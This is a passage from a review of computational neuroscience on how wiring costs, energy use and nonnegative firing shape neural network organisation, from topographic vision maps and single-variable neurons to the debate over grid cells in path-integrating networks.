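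Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, kept the positions and changed the connections instead. They studied the worm, a network of 1,000 regions traced in brain scans of five people, and a computer chip. The table gives the average connection length as a percentage of its length under random wiring:

| Network | Actual wiring | Shortest wiring |
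|---|---|---|
| **Worm** | 60 | 1.5 |
| **Human brain** | 42 | 20 |
| **Computer chip** | 71 | 11 |

A brain with the shortest possible wiring would connect almost only neighbouring elements, and it would work poorly. Bassett and colleagues used Rent's rule, an observation from chip design, to measure what the extra wiring provides. Under this rule, the number of connections that cross the boundary of a block of n circuit elements grows roughly as nᵖ. In a three-dimensional grid with only local links, p is 2/3, because the number of connections grows with the block's surface area. They found p to be about 0.78 for the human brain and 0.77 for the worm. The chip had a p of 0.73, compared with 1/2 for a flat grid with only local links. All three networks therefore have more long-distance connections than a local grid. More powerful chips also have higher exponents.

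A chip and a worm share no sensory environment, so this resemblance is hard to attribute to environment statistics. Both have to process information in a small space, using wires that take up room and consume energy. However, chip designers shorten wires deliberately, while the worm's wiring evolved.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a compromise between short wires and short paths is enough to reproduce real connections. They fixed the positions of 103 macaque cortical areas and 276 worm neurons, kept the number of connections, and chose the connections afresh to minimise

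α × (wiring length) + (1 − α) × (path length)

with both lengths normalised. When only path length counted, the worm's network formed a single hub linked to every other neuron, and the remaining connections looked random. When only wiring counted, nearly all connections were short and there were no hubs. Over a range of intermediate weights, the reconstructed networks had modules like the real ones, and some of their hubs coincided with real hubs.

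The modules came from how the neurons cluster in space, for instance in the worm's head and tail. Chen and colleagues took those positions from the animal, so their model can explain the connections given a layout, but not the layout itself. The model also predicted short connections better than long ones, and they concluded that other factors must matter too.

### Recurrent networks with a penalty on distance

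Chen and colleagues' reconstructed networks performed no task. Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues added one in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (2023). They placed 100 recurrent units at fixed points in a three-dimensional grid. Each network saw a goal location, had to remember it, and then chose which of the available moves led towards it. Training minimised the task error plus

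γ Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra factor cᵢⱼ is communicability, which measures how easily signals pass between two units by all routes through the network, with longer routes counting less.

The researchers trained 1,000 of these networks and 1,000 controls, varying the strength of the penalty in both groups. The controls had an ordinary penalty on the sum of |wᵢⱼ|, which makes a network sparse but ignores distance. The spatial networks developed modules and short paths, and units with similar functions ended up close together. Their single units also responded to combinations of task variables, which is called mixed selectivity, and their code used little energy. These features appeared together in the same networks, and Achterberg and colleagues argue that neuroscientists who study them separately may be seeing the results of a single optimisation.

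The spatial penalty differs from the control penalty in both distance and communicability, so this comparison can't show that distance alone is enough to produce the features. It also can't show whether the features depend on the input, because both groups learned the same task.

Modules are weak evidence for wiring costs because other constraints also produce them. Qian and colleagues' networks, described in the previous section, split into modules because of Poisson-like noise, with no penalty on distance. Liang and colleagues simulated 50,000 spiking neurons in 100 patches and moved most of the connections between patches to within them. Wiring length and energy use from firing both fell by orders of magnitude, so a limit on firing could favour modules too. The form of the modules may be more informative. In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024),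 Sheeran, Ham and colleagues found that distance-penalised networks had unusually orderly connections, which the researchers could readily interpret from the known constraints. The same was true of spiking networks as well as ordinary ones.

Researchers could also choose the strength of the penalty after seeing which values give brain-like results. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) reports that the best range for its distance penalty was 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the size of the network. A resemblance to brains is more convincing if the penalty strength that produces it also works best for the task.

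Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, provide some evidence that it is. They trained four classes of recurrent network (plain networks, continuous-time networks, neural ordinary differential equations and gated recurrent units) to recognise handwritten digits, hand gestures and people's movements. Each network had 131 hidden units placed at random on a circle, with fewer than 10 percent of the possible connections between them. The loss was the task error plus η times the wiring cost, and training repeatedly removed connections and grew new ones.

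The wiring penalty improved accuracy in all four classes. In gated recurrent units trained on the movement task, Zhang, Moore and colleagues varied η from 0.00001 to 0.01. As η increased, accuracy sometimes rose at first, then stayed high over a range of values and finally fell. Modularity peaked near the range where accuracy was highest, so tuning η for accuracy alone would also have produced a strongly modular network. Removing different modules damaged the recognition of different movements.

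Networks with the penalty could also match the distribution of connection lengths in *C. elegans*, especially when they performed well. But part of this match comes from the training procedure, which favoured short connections even apart from the penalty because new connections formed with a probability inversely proportional to their length.

### Maps in vision networks

Neurons in primate visual cortex form maps. In V1 the preferred orientation changes smoothly from one neuron to the next, except at points called pinwheels, where all orientations meet. Higher areas contain clusters of neurons that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. An ordinary convolutional network can't develop such maps because it applies the same filters at every position. Several groups have therefore given a network's units positions on a simulated sheet of cortex, and similar methods have since been tried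 in language models.

*A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in high-level visual cortex* (Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, 2022) used an explicit wiring penalty. Its network had a series of sheets that stood for the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, and learned to recognise faces, objects and scenes. The penalty on a connection grew with its length, both within a sheet and between sheets. Units could only excite, not inhibit, units in the next sheet, as long-range neurons in the cortex do. Under these two constraints, separate clusters for faces, objects and scenes formed, although the design did not assign a place to any category. This is evidence that evolution did not need to build a dedicated face area, since a general wiring constraint and experience with faces may be enough.

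In 2024 Eshed Margalit and colleagues introduced the topographic deep artificial neural network, or TDANN, which has no explicit wiring penalty. Its spatial rule favors more similar responses in nearby units than in distant ones. With a moderate weight on this rule, the network developed both V1-like orientation maps and category clusters. The maps broke up when the weight was too low and became smoother than the brain's when it was too high. More weight also shortened the connections needed between layers but made object recognition somewhat worse.

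Margalit and colleagues got better maps when the network learned to match different views of the same image without category labels than when it learned to name objects. Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Topographic DCNNs Trained on a Single Self-Supervised Task Capture the Functional Organization*, had found the same for the larger-scale division of human visual cortex into separate processing streams. The match was again best when the spatial rule had a suitable weight. The best match therefore depended on the training objective as well as on the spatial rule and the images.

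The TDANN does not reproduce every map. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* (2025) reports that the model separated animate from inanimate objects, as the underside of the human visual cortex does. It did not reproduce the layout on the side of the brain, which is organized by the actions that objects are used for. This may be because learning from still photographs does little to make a network represent actions.

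Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, ran the most informative controls. Each unit in their networks learned its own weights, and a smoothness penalty of strength α pushed neighbouring units towards similar weights. They trained these networks, with α set to 0, 1, 10 or 100, and a convolutional network of the same size on photographs from 565 categories.

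With α at 0, networks trained on the same photographs developed no smooth maps, and units with different preferences were mixed in a salt-and-pepper arrangement. At higher values of α, orientation maps with pinwheels appeared in the first layer, and clusters for faces, tools and scenes appeared in the last. The tendency of neighbouring parts of a photograph to look alike is therefore not enough to produce a map. The V1 of mice and rats has a similar salt-and-pepper arrangement, with many orientation-selective cells but no orientation map, so cells can be selective without a map.

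Lu and colleagues also asked 30 people to identify objects that flashed for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 places on a screen. People recognise some kinds of object better in some places than in others. The table shows how well each network's accuracy across the screen correlated with people's, and how well it matched the differences between categories. Energy is measured as in Ali and colleagues' work on predictive coding, and is given relative to the network with α = 0.

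| Network | Accuracy (%) | Energy | Match to human accuracy by location | Match to differences between categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Convolutional** | 43.2 | 1,035 | 0.096 | 0.020 |
| **α = 0** | 36.9 | 100 | 0.235 | 0.081 |
| **α = 1** | 34.5 | 95 | 0.292 | 0.070 |
| **α = 10** | 36.0 | 64 | 0.306 | 0.185 |
| **α = 100** | 35.8 | 37 | 0.333 | 0.153 |

The noise ceilings for the last two columns were 0.869 and 0.667, so even the best network left most of the human pattern unexplained. Most of the loss in accuracy relative to the convolutional network came from letting each unit learn its own weights, and the smoothness penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. Energy use fell by almost two thirds at the highest α, although the penalty applied to differences between weights and not to activity. A constraint on layout can therefore produce energy savings that look like the result of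 an energy constraint.

### Does wiring decide where and experience decide what?

These experiments suggest that wiring determines where the brain represents something and experience determines what it represents. Brain scans offer some support for this. In *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy*, Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2026) compared scans of 414 people to see whether the same task produced activity in the same places, and whether people's brains distinguished between tasks in the same way (their representational geometry). In higher-order cortex, which combines information from several senses, people had similar geometry despite quite different layouts. Artificial networks that start from different random weights show a similar pattern.

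They then analysed 394 twins and found that layouts were more heritable, while representations were more sensitive to the environment in which people developed. Another version of the abstract, *Cortical maps diverge, representations converge along cortical hierarchy*, reports only the difference in heritability.

Heritability is the share of the variation between people that genetic differences account for. Researchers estimate it from how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. The team's earlier paper, *Common representations underlie idiosyncratic neural topographies* (2025), puts heritability at 0.04 for layout (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.06) and 0.01 for geometry (−0.02 to 0.05). In the usual twin model, a heritability of 0.04 means that the correlation between identical twins is only 0.02 higher than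 between fraternal twins. The intervals for layout and geometry overlap, so these figures are weak evidence that the two differ.

The 2025 paper also found no effect of the early environment that twins share, from which Petre and colleagues inferred that people learn the geometry from surroundings common to everyone in the study. They could be right, but twin studies can't detect a genetic or environmental cause that everyone shares. Genes give almost everyone five fingers on each hand, yet the heritability of finger number is low because many differences come from accidents. If genes built the same representational geometry in everyone, its heritability would be low too.

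A second twin study found that genes affect how brain tissue processes information as well as where it does so. In *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity*, Gruskin, Vieira and colleagues (2026) analysed brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of imaging data. The scans were of 178 people watching film clips, including 51 pairs of identical and 34 pairs of fraternal twins. The time course of activity was heritable across the cortex. To separate the effects of layout from those of processing, they used hyperalignment, which matches parts of different people's brains by function instead of position. Part of the heritability came from layout, and part came from how the tissue processes information, including how long activity in a region tends to persist. However, time courses are not the same as representational geometry, so the two twin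 studies don't directly contradict each other.

Experience can also change where things are represented. Lu and colleagues' networks developed their most varied features at the centre of the sheet, where the photographs usually showed the object, and repetitive ones towards the edge. Neither the architecture nor the smoothness penalty favoured the centre. When the researchers shifted all the training images 30 pixels towards the bottom right, the region of varied features moved with them. The images therefore determined which part of the map was most detailed in these networks, although the smoothness penalty created the map itself.

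The effect of the training objective is less consistent. When Lu and colleagues trained networks with α = 10 to match views of an image rather than name objects, the maps stayed largely the same, but the behavioural match to people's category differences fell from 0.185 to about zero. Sander and Hasson (2026), in *Similar Accuracy but Different Topographies under Cross-Entropy and Contrastive Learning*, made a similar comparison on a smaller set of photographs and found different layouts at similar accuracy.

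Layout constraints can also change which features a network learns. The units in Lu and colleagues' networks and in Margalit and colleagues' TDANN had fixed positions, so the networks could satisfy their spatial rules only by changing what the units responded to. In Lu and colleagues' networks, many units near the edge became nearly identical. With α at 10, removing the quarter of units in the most uniform regions lowered accuracy from 36 to 29 percent, while removing the quarter in the most varied regions lowered it to 10 percent. Margalit and colleagues found that the TDANN's representations were more brain-like than those of networks without the spatial rule.

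The evidence from brains is also mixed. Petre and colleagues found that differences in layout did go with differences in representation in sensory and motor areas with a lot of myelin, the fatty insulation around axons. They suggest that strong constraints on the circuit leave fewer ways to implement the same representation. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* (2026) describes recurrent networks whose units had the positions of real brain regions. Only spatially embedded networks predicted recorded brain activity, and only with the true arrangement of regions. Similar activity in neighbouring regions was not enough. However, the recordings are also arranged by region, so part of this success may be a match in layout rather than content.

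In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other functions, including some in higher cognition. The review *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (2026) describes one account in which long-range connections determine what information a region can receive, while experience and the demands of behaviour determine which of that information it comes to represent. Without signals from the eyes, inputs from other parts of the brain may dominate. On this account, wiring limits what a region can represent as well as where it does so, and losing one kind of input changes what the region represents but not its location.

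## Why some neurons code for a single variable

The need to keep connections between neurons short can explain why neurons with similar tuning sit together, but not why so many neurons are tuned to a single variable. In the entorhinal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus that helps animals navigate, grid cells track the animal's position, and object-vector cells fire when an object is at a particular distance and direction from the animal. If every cell responded to a mix of the animal's position and the object's relative location, the rest of the brain could recover both just as well.

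Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, trace this separation to two constraints: firing rates can't be negative, and activity uses energy. In the earlier example of two neurons, the pure code used less energy than the mixed one because of these constraints, but changing the statistics can reverse that result.

### The two-neuron example in full

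In the aligned (pure) code, one neuron carries x and the other y. The rotated (mixed) code turns this by 45 degrees, so the neurons carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Each neuron's mean squared activity equals the variance of its signal plus the square of its baseline.

If x and y are uniform on the square from −1 to 1, every signal has a variance of 1/3 in both codes. The aligned code has a baseline of 1, so its total mean squared activity is 2 × (1/3 + 1) = 8/3. The rotated code has a baseline of √2, so its total is 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 14/3.

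Now suppose x and y are uniform on the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1, which gives each a variance of 1/6. Either variable can still reach −1, though only when the other is zero, so the aligned code needs the same baseline as before. It uses 1/6 + 1 = 7/6 per neuron, or 7/3 in total. The sum x + y never falls below −1, so the rotated signals never fall below −1/√2. Each neuron in the rotated code therefore uses 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, or 4/3 in total.

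| | Aligned code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| **Square, negative firing forbidden** | 8/3 | 14/3 |
| **Diamond, negative firing forbidden** | 7/3 | 4/3 |
| **Square, negative firing allowed** | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **Diamond, negative firing allowed** | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first two rows have the same constraint but opposite answers because their statistics differ. Correlation can't explain the difference, since x and y are uncorrelated in both shapes.

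### Range matters more than independence

Whittington and colleagues proved that the aligned code wins for any number of independent variables that share a variance σ² and a range from −a to a. If V is the total variance of the neurons' activity, the lowest possible energy is

(1 + a²/σ²) V + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|

where Mⱼₖ is the weight of variable k in neuron j. For a given V, only the second term depends on how the neurons share out the variables, and it vanishes only when no neuron carries more than one. For the rotated code on the square it equals 2, which is the gap between 14/3 and 8/3.

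In small linear networks trained on mixtures of six independent variables, the hidden units separated the variables when training included a nonnegativity constraint and penalties on both activity and weights. Removing any one of these three left the units coding for mixtures of variables.

A sparsity penalty was no substitute for a ban on negative firing. When x and y are spread evenly over the square, the average of |x| + |y| is 1, but the same average for the rotated signals is about 0.94, so penalising absolute activity alone favours mixing the variables. Olshausen and Field's sparse code could separate the causes of natural images because those causes are usually near zero rather than spread evenly over their range.

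The argument doesn't require the variables to be independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) compares one mixed neuron, which codes for two variables, with the two pure neurons that could replace it. For uncorrelated variables, mixing saves energy only if the mixed neuron's squared baseline is smaller than the sum of the pure neurons' squared baselines. If both variables can take the values that require the largest baselines at the same time, the mixed baseline is the sum of the pure ones. Mixing then uses more energy, because the square of a sum of positive numbers exceeds the sum of their squares. The result therefore depends on whether these extreme combinations ever occur, and hardly at all on how often they do.

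For linear codes, this becomes an exact test. If two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1, the best code separates them if the smallest convex shape around the data encloses a circle of radius 1. (If the variables were correlated, the circle would become a tilted ellipse.) The square encloses the circle, so the best code separates the variables, but the diamond fits inside the circle, so the variables mix. The disc from the first section coincides with the circle, which is why the two codes tied there.

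The best code can be surprisingly sensitive to rare combinations of values. If two variables are each 1 or −1 and agree 99 percent of the time, they are nearly duplicates, but the best code still gives each its own neurons because all four combinations occur. In one simulated dataset, deleting a single point turned a separated code into a mixed one. This sensitivity comes from requiring perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues let accuracy trade off against energy, the best code ignored very rare combinations.

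### Tests on networks and on grid cells

The theory covers linear codes, so Dorrell and colleagues tested whether nonlinear networks follow the same pattern. They trained one network on images with a single bright pixel to output which region the pixel was in and where it lay within that region. When the two answers varied independently, separate hidden units encoded them, but only with the biological constraints in place. Removing the corner combinations from the training images made individual units encode both answers. Correlating the answers to the same degree while keeping every corner had much less effect, as did removing combinations along the diagonal. An autoencoder and a network trained on realistic images behaved similarly.

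Recurrent networks that produced two rhythms are a clearer example. If one rhythm is cos t and the other is cos 2t, they never reach their lowest values together, because the second is at its maximum whenever the first is at its minimum. Networks represented such pairs with neurons that coded for both rhythms. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the rhythms eventually came close to every combination of their highest and lowest values, and the networks represented them in separate neurons.

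The neural data come from two experiments, published in 2019, on grid cells in rodents searching for rewards. Charlotte Boccara and colleagues found that the cells' firing patterns warped towards the rewarded places, so that the cells responded to a mixture of position and reward. William Butler and colleagues found that the patterns rotated but still coded position alone. Reward and position were statistically dependent in both experiments, so independence can't explain the difference. But Butler's animals alternated between running to a particular rewarded place and foraging for scattered rewards, so every combination of position and reward was possible. Boccara's group kept the possible reward sites fixed for the day, so many combinations never occurred.

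Dorrell and colleagues simulated this with a network that had to output its position and its displacement from a reward. They varied the share of rooms in which the reward sat in one of two fixed places. The network had separate cells for position and displacement, and its cells mixed the two only when every room had fixed rewards.

The simulation fits the results well, but those results were already known, and the two experiments differed in more than where the rewards were placed. Whittington and colleagues note that the animals whose grids warped also ran the same paths repeatedly. The simulation predicts that a few sessions with scattered rewards should be enough to keep each cell coding for a single variable, which could be tested in one group of animals.

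### When codes need not be linear

Whittington and colleagues' main theorem originally left out the assumption that each neuron's activity is a linear function of the variables. A later correction adds the assumption and shows why the result fails without it. For example, four neurons can separately carry the positive and negative halves of the two rotated signals. Each neuron then mixes x and y, but none needs a baseline, and the total energy on the square is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with equally large readout weights. (The 4/3 is lower than the 8/3 above because larger readout weights allow weaker activity.)

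Splitting x and y themselves in the same way also uses 2/3. So once neurons can divide a signal into ON and OFF halves, as the retina does, a ban on negative firing and a penalty on squared activity no longer favour either code. This is a gap in the theory, since ON and OFF cells are common.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, worked out when such splitting saves energy. For a variable I that is never negative, a single channel is best if

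P(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩

where the angle brackets denote averages. If a feature is absent with probability q and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold is q = 3/7. Features absent more than about 43 percent of the time should then have ON neurons only. This would explain why the retina splits brightness, which is always changing, while cortical neurons that respond to rare features have no OFF partners.

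In the same work, a nonnegative code has only one possible set of tuning curves, apart from the order of the neurons, if the neurons' responses differ enough from one another. Any rotation that did more than reorder the neurons would make some activity negative. Two neurons with heavily overlapping tuning can still be replaced by rotated mixtures of the two without any activity becoming negative. Comparing single neurons in a brain and a network therefore makes sense only for some populations.

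With nonlinear codes, the case for nonnegativity depends on experiments. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on the same 11 cognitive tasks with two kinds of unit. Softplus units always have positive outputs, while tanh units range from −1 to 1. For a pair of unrelated tasks, the researchers looked for parts of the network whose removal would harm one task and spare the other, and scored how selective the damage was:

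| Parts made of | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole units** | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| **Rotated combinations of units** | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The tanh network also separated the tasks, but along directions that didn't line up with its units. This is expected if nonnegativity prevents a network from freely rotating its representation. But tanh units also have a maximum output, which softplus units lack, so the sign of the output may not fully explain the difference.

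If nothing favours neurons that code for a single variable, mixed codes should be the default, because there are many more of them. *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses this to explain why its networks mixed variables without any incentive to do so. The codes in trained vision networks are not that arbitrary, since *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that units in separately trained networks match better than chance, even across different architectures.

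### A few details that break symmetries

In a 2026 essay, Whittington and Dorrell generalize from these results, arguing that surprisingly few biological details determine a brain's algorithms and the tuning of its neurons. They argue that most details help implement whatever algorithm the brain runs, much as the doping of silicon does in a computer chip, while a few limit which algorithms are possible, as a computer's finite memory does.

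The few constraints that matter are those that break the symmetries of scale, rotation and permutation, chiefly energy use, nonnegativity and wiring costs. Any energy penalty other than a squared one also breaks the rotational symmetry, and genetic cell types, like wiring costs, stop neurons from being interchangeable. Whittington and Dorrell attribute the hexagonal pattern of grid cells to constraints of this kind combined with task structure. They consider ion channels, spiking, dendrites, glia and oscillations, among others, less important.

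Their boldest claim is that energy can determine which algorithm a network uses. The example is a variant of XOR, which here means deciding whether two inputs, each 1 or −1, have the same sign. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) added a third input that equals Δ when the signs match and −Δ when they differ, so it reveals the answer by itself. A network with one hidden layer can then solve the task in two ways.

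- It can read the third input with two hidden units, one for each sign. If the incoming weights are ±α and the outgoing ones ±β, a correct answer requires αβΔ = 1. The smallest sum of squared weights that satisfies this is 4/Δ.
- It can give each of the four input patterns its own hidden unit. A correct answer then requires αβ√(2 + Δ²) = 1, where α is the length of each unit's incoming weight vector, and the smallest sum is 8/√(2 + Δ²).

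At Δ = 0.5, the penalty is 8 for the first solution and about 5.3 for the second. At Δ = 1, it is 4 for the first and about 4.6 for the second. The first solution becomes the better one once Δ exceeds √(2/3), or about 0.82. Looking at the hidden units would immediately show which algorithm the network was using.

Learning speed could also explain the switch, since the network ends up with whichever solution it learns faster. Jarvis and colleagues had already derived the same threshold this way, with no argument about energy. A network with no penalty on its weights could therefore change algorithm at the same point, so the example can't show that the penalty is responsible. As with the square and the diamond, the input changes here too, and strengthening the third input is enough to replace one algorithm with another while the penalty stays fixed.

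### Neurons that mix several variables

Much of the cortex doesn't fit the two-neuron example. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 recorded units from 43 cortical regions of mice performing a complex task. Within individual areas, they found groups of neurons with similar response profiles only in the primary sensory areas, according to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*. Such groups did appear when they compared neurons from different areas.

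Mixing variables may be useful in itself. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues) explains that neurons which combine variables nonlinearly let a simple readout make many more distinctions. In the XOR problem, for example, the readout must tell whether x and y have the same sign. No weighted sum of one neuron for x and one for y can do this, but it becomes trivial with a third neuron that responds to the product xy. On this view, mixing makes the brain's code less tidy but more flexible, and the energy theory does not include flexibility as an objective.

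Cortical neurons can't fire negatively either, so the freedom to rotate doesn't explain the mouse results. Defenders of the energy theory have two other replies. One is that some of the mixing is an artefact. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal tracking three objects whose positions were correlated, and each of its neurons coded for a single object. To an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third appeared to mix the other two. The same could well happen in real recordings, because nobody knows every variable that a brain area encodes. Dorrell and colleagues don't think this explains all the mixing. They accept that cells tuned to both position and velocity really do mix them, because updating a sense of position requires both.

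The other reply is that the theory predicts mixing whenever some combinations of variables never occur, and a laboratory task may use only a few of the possible combinations. Whittington and colleagues suggest something similar, that overtrained animals may sort each trial into one of a few familiar types. But the theory can then accommodate both pure and mixed neurons, unless someone measures the joint range of the variables before looking at the neurons. A better test would add the missing combinations to a task. If energy explains the mixing, each neuron should then come to code for a single variable. If the mixing serves flexible readout, it should persist as long as the task requires that flexibility. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute reports that Stefano Fusi, one of the researchers behind the mouse study, would like to see whether neurons act more as generalists or specialists depending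 on the task.

Whittington and Dorrell describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated". Some neurons compute with the timing of spikes rather than their rate, which a model built on firing rates can't capture. Testing the thesis also requires knowing what a brain area computes and by what algorithm. Their best cases come from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. They admit that in vision the algorithm is unknown, and often the task is unknown too.

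## Grid cells and the choice of constraints after the fact

Neuroscientists know more about what the brain computes in navigation than in vision, so navigation should be a good test of whether constraints explain a representation. An animal that wanders in the dark can often return straight home because it keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements. Researchers call this path integration, and many think grid cells carry it out.

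A grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a lattice of equilateral triangles. The lattice is usually called hexagonal because each place has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another, so together the cells cover the whole room. A rodent has a handful of modules, each with its own spacing.

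A corridor with 60 positions shows why such a code might be useful. If each position had its own place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that typically fires in one or a few places, the corridor would take 60 cells. Three modules that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 positions need only 12 cells, because the same combination of active cells doesn't recur for 60 positions. The code is also simple to update, because one step forward moves the activity to the next cell in each module, wherever the animal is. If each cell fired at an irregular set of places instead, the brain could still tell positions apart, but it would have to learn a separate update for every combination.

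The example shows what grid cells could do, but it assumes them from the start, so it can't show that path integration leads to them. Training a network on path integration could show this, because the network could learn a different code instead.

### Networks that learned to track position

In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to compute an animal's coordinates from its velocity. Some units fired in stripes and others in lattices, but the lattices were often square. That year Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a larger network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells. They used dropout, randomly silencing about half the units in one layer during training, and some units in that layer developed roughly hexagonal patterns. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues found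 that these units' patterns were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues set out to connect hand-tuned circuits that form hexagonal patterns with models that learn a navigation task. In the full version, a recurrent network receives the velocity of an animal moving around a square room and has to produce the activity of a set of place cells. The researchers varied the shape of these target cells' responses and whether the network's own units could have negative outputs. A plain target's response is highest at its centre and falls off with distance in a bell curve. A centre-surround target's response also drops below zero in a ring around the centre, much like that of a retinal ganglion cell.

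| Target cells | Network units | Learned pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad, no surround** | May be negative | Square lattices |
| **Centre-surround** | May be negative | Irregular patches |
| **Centre-surround** | Never negative | Hexagonal lattices |

Banino's architecture and a simple feedforward network gave the same results, although the ban on negative values applied to connections in the feedforward network and to outputs in Banino's. The feedforward network received no velocity signal and did no path integration, so the hexagons can't depend on path integration alone.

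### Why a ban on negative firing favours hexagons

Sorscher and colleagues explain the table by considering a single unit whose activity across the room is g. If P contains the target activity of every place cell at every position, the best g minimises

‖P − ggᵀP‖² + σ(g), with gᵀg = 1

The first term measures how badly g reconstructs the place cells, and σ(g) penalises negative activity. Any g is a sum of waves across the room, and a wave helps the reconstruction in proportion to its power in the target code. For centre-surround targets, this power peaks at one wavelength, so the best waves all have about that wavelength but can run in any direction. Without the penalty, every mixture of these waves is equally good, and the network learns irregular patches. If the targets are so broad that the best wavelength is close to the width of the room, the only waves that fit run parallel to the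 walls, and adding them gives a square lattice.

The penalty on negative activity decides between the mixtures. As in the two-neuron example, a unit that can't go negative needs a baseline high enough to lift its lowest point to zero. Suppose each wave ranges from −1 to 1 and all the waves peak together at one point:

| Waves | Pattern | Lowest value | Variance | Squared baseline divided by variance |
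|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | Stripes | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Two, at right angles** | Square lattice | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Three, 120 degrees apart** | Hexagonal lattice | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Three waves need the smallest baseline for a given amount of useful variation because all three are never at their lowest in the same place. Wherever two are at their lowest, the third is at its highest. Sorscher and colleagues prove a more general result for their penalty, which favours sets of three waves whose directions and wavelengths form an equilateral triangle.

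The constraint that firing rates can't be negative certainly applies to neurons, but the argument also requires targets that strongly favour a single wavelength, and the animal's surroundings don't provide them.

### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often path integration produces grid cells when the modeller's other choices vary. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, nonlinearities, training methods and targets in a simulated room 2.2 metres square. A network passed the path integration test if its average error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry.

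Most networks learned to path integrate, but few developed grid cells. No network trained to report Cartesian or polar coordinates did, and neither did any with bell-curve targets. Grid cells appeared reliably only with difference-of-softmaxes targets, which subtract a wide bump from a narrow one after scaling both to the same sum across the target cells.

Whether grids form depends heavily on this scaling. The earlier papers described the target as a difference of two bell curves of equal height, but their code used softmaxes. Two curves of equal height cancel at the centre, so the target described in the papers has no peak, and networks trained on it formed no grids. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 1,086 runs with other relative heights, within the range where Sorscher's theory allows lattices. Only one run did better than the softmax target, and two others with the same settings but different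 random starting weights did not.

The proportion of networks with grid cells depends on which settings the researchers sampled, so it doesn't measure how likely path integration is to produce them. The researchers concentrated on settings close to those already known to produce grid cells, which should have made grid cells more common. Their stronger finding, that networks without grid cells can track position just as accurately, doesn't depend on the sampling.

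The successful networks also differed from brains. Each developed only one module, and the width of the target bumps determined the spacing of its lattice, so the modeller chose the spacing rather than predicting it. Real place cells have firing fields of different sizes, and many fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target cells this variety, the networks located the animal as accurately as before but no longer formed grids.

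In 2021, Aran Nayebi and colleagues had nevertheless reported that such networks predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the linear fit from network activity to neural recordings can combine more independent patterns when the activity has more dimensions. Across five architectures, those with higher-dimensional activity did predict neural recordings better, but they warn that this correlation isn't strong evidence yet.

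### The replies and what remains in dispute

Sorscher and colleagues replied later in 2022 that their theory already explained which settings produce grids, and that *No Free Lunch* amounted to accusing them of fine-tuning without disclosing it. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that the modellers had chosen unlikely targets that lead to grids and then credited path integration with the result. They said they did not object to tuning itself.

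Part of this disagreement is about presentation, and both sides are partly right. The summary of the 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues attributes hexagonal grids to path integration "under simple biologically plausible constraints" and doesn't mention the shape of the targets. But a shorter notice on the same page describes centre-surround outputs as essential, so the requirement was not hidden.

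Other disagreements are about results. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the reply claimed that grids are robust to the width of the targets but tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. When they tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, modest changes could remove the grids. They found the same sensitivity in networks of 4,096 units, the size used in the reply.

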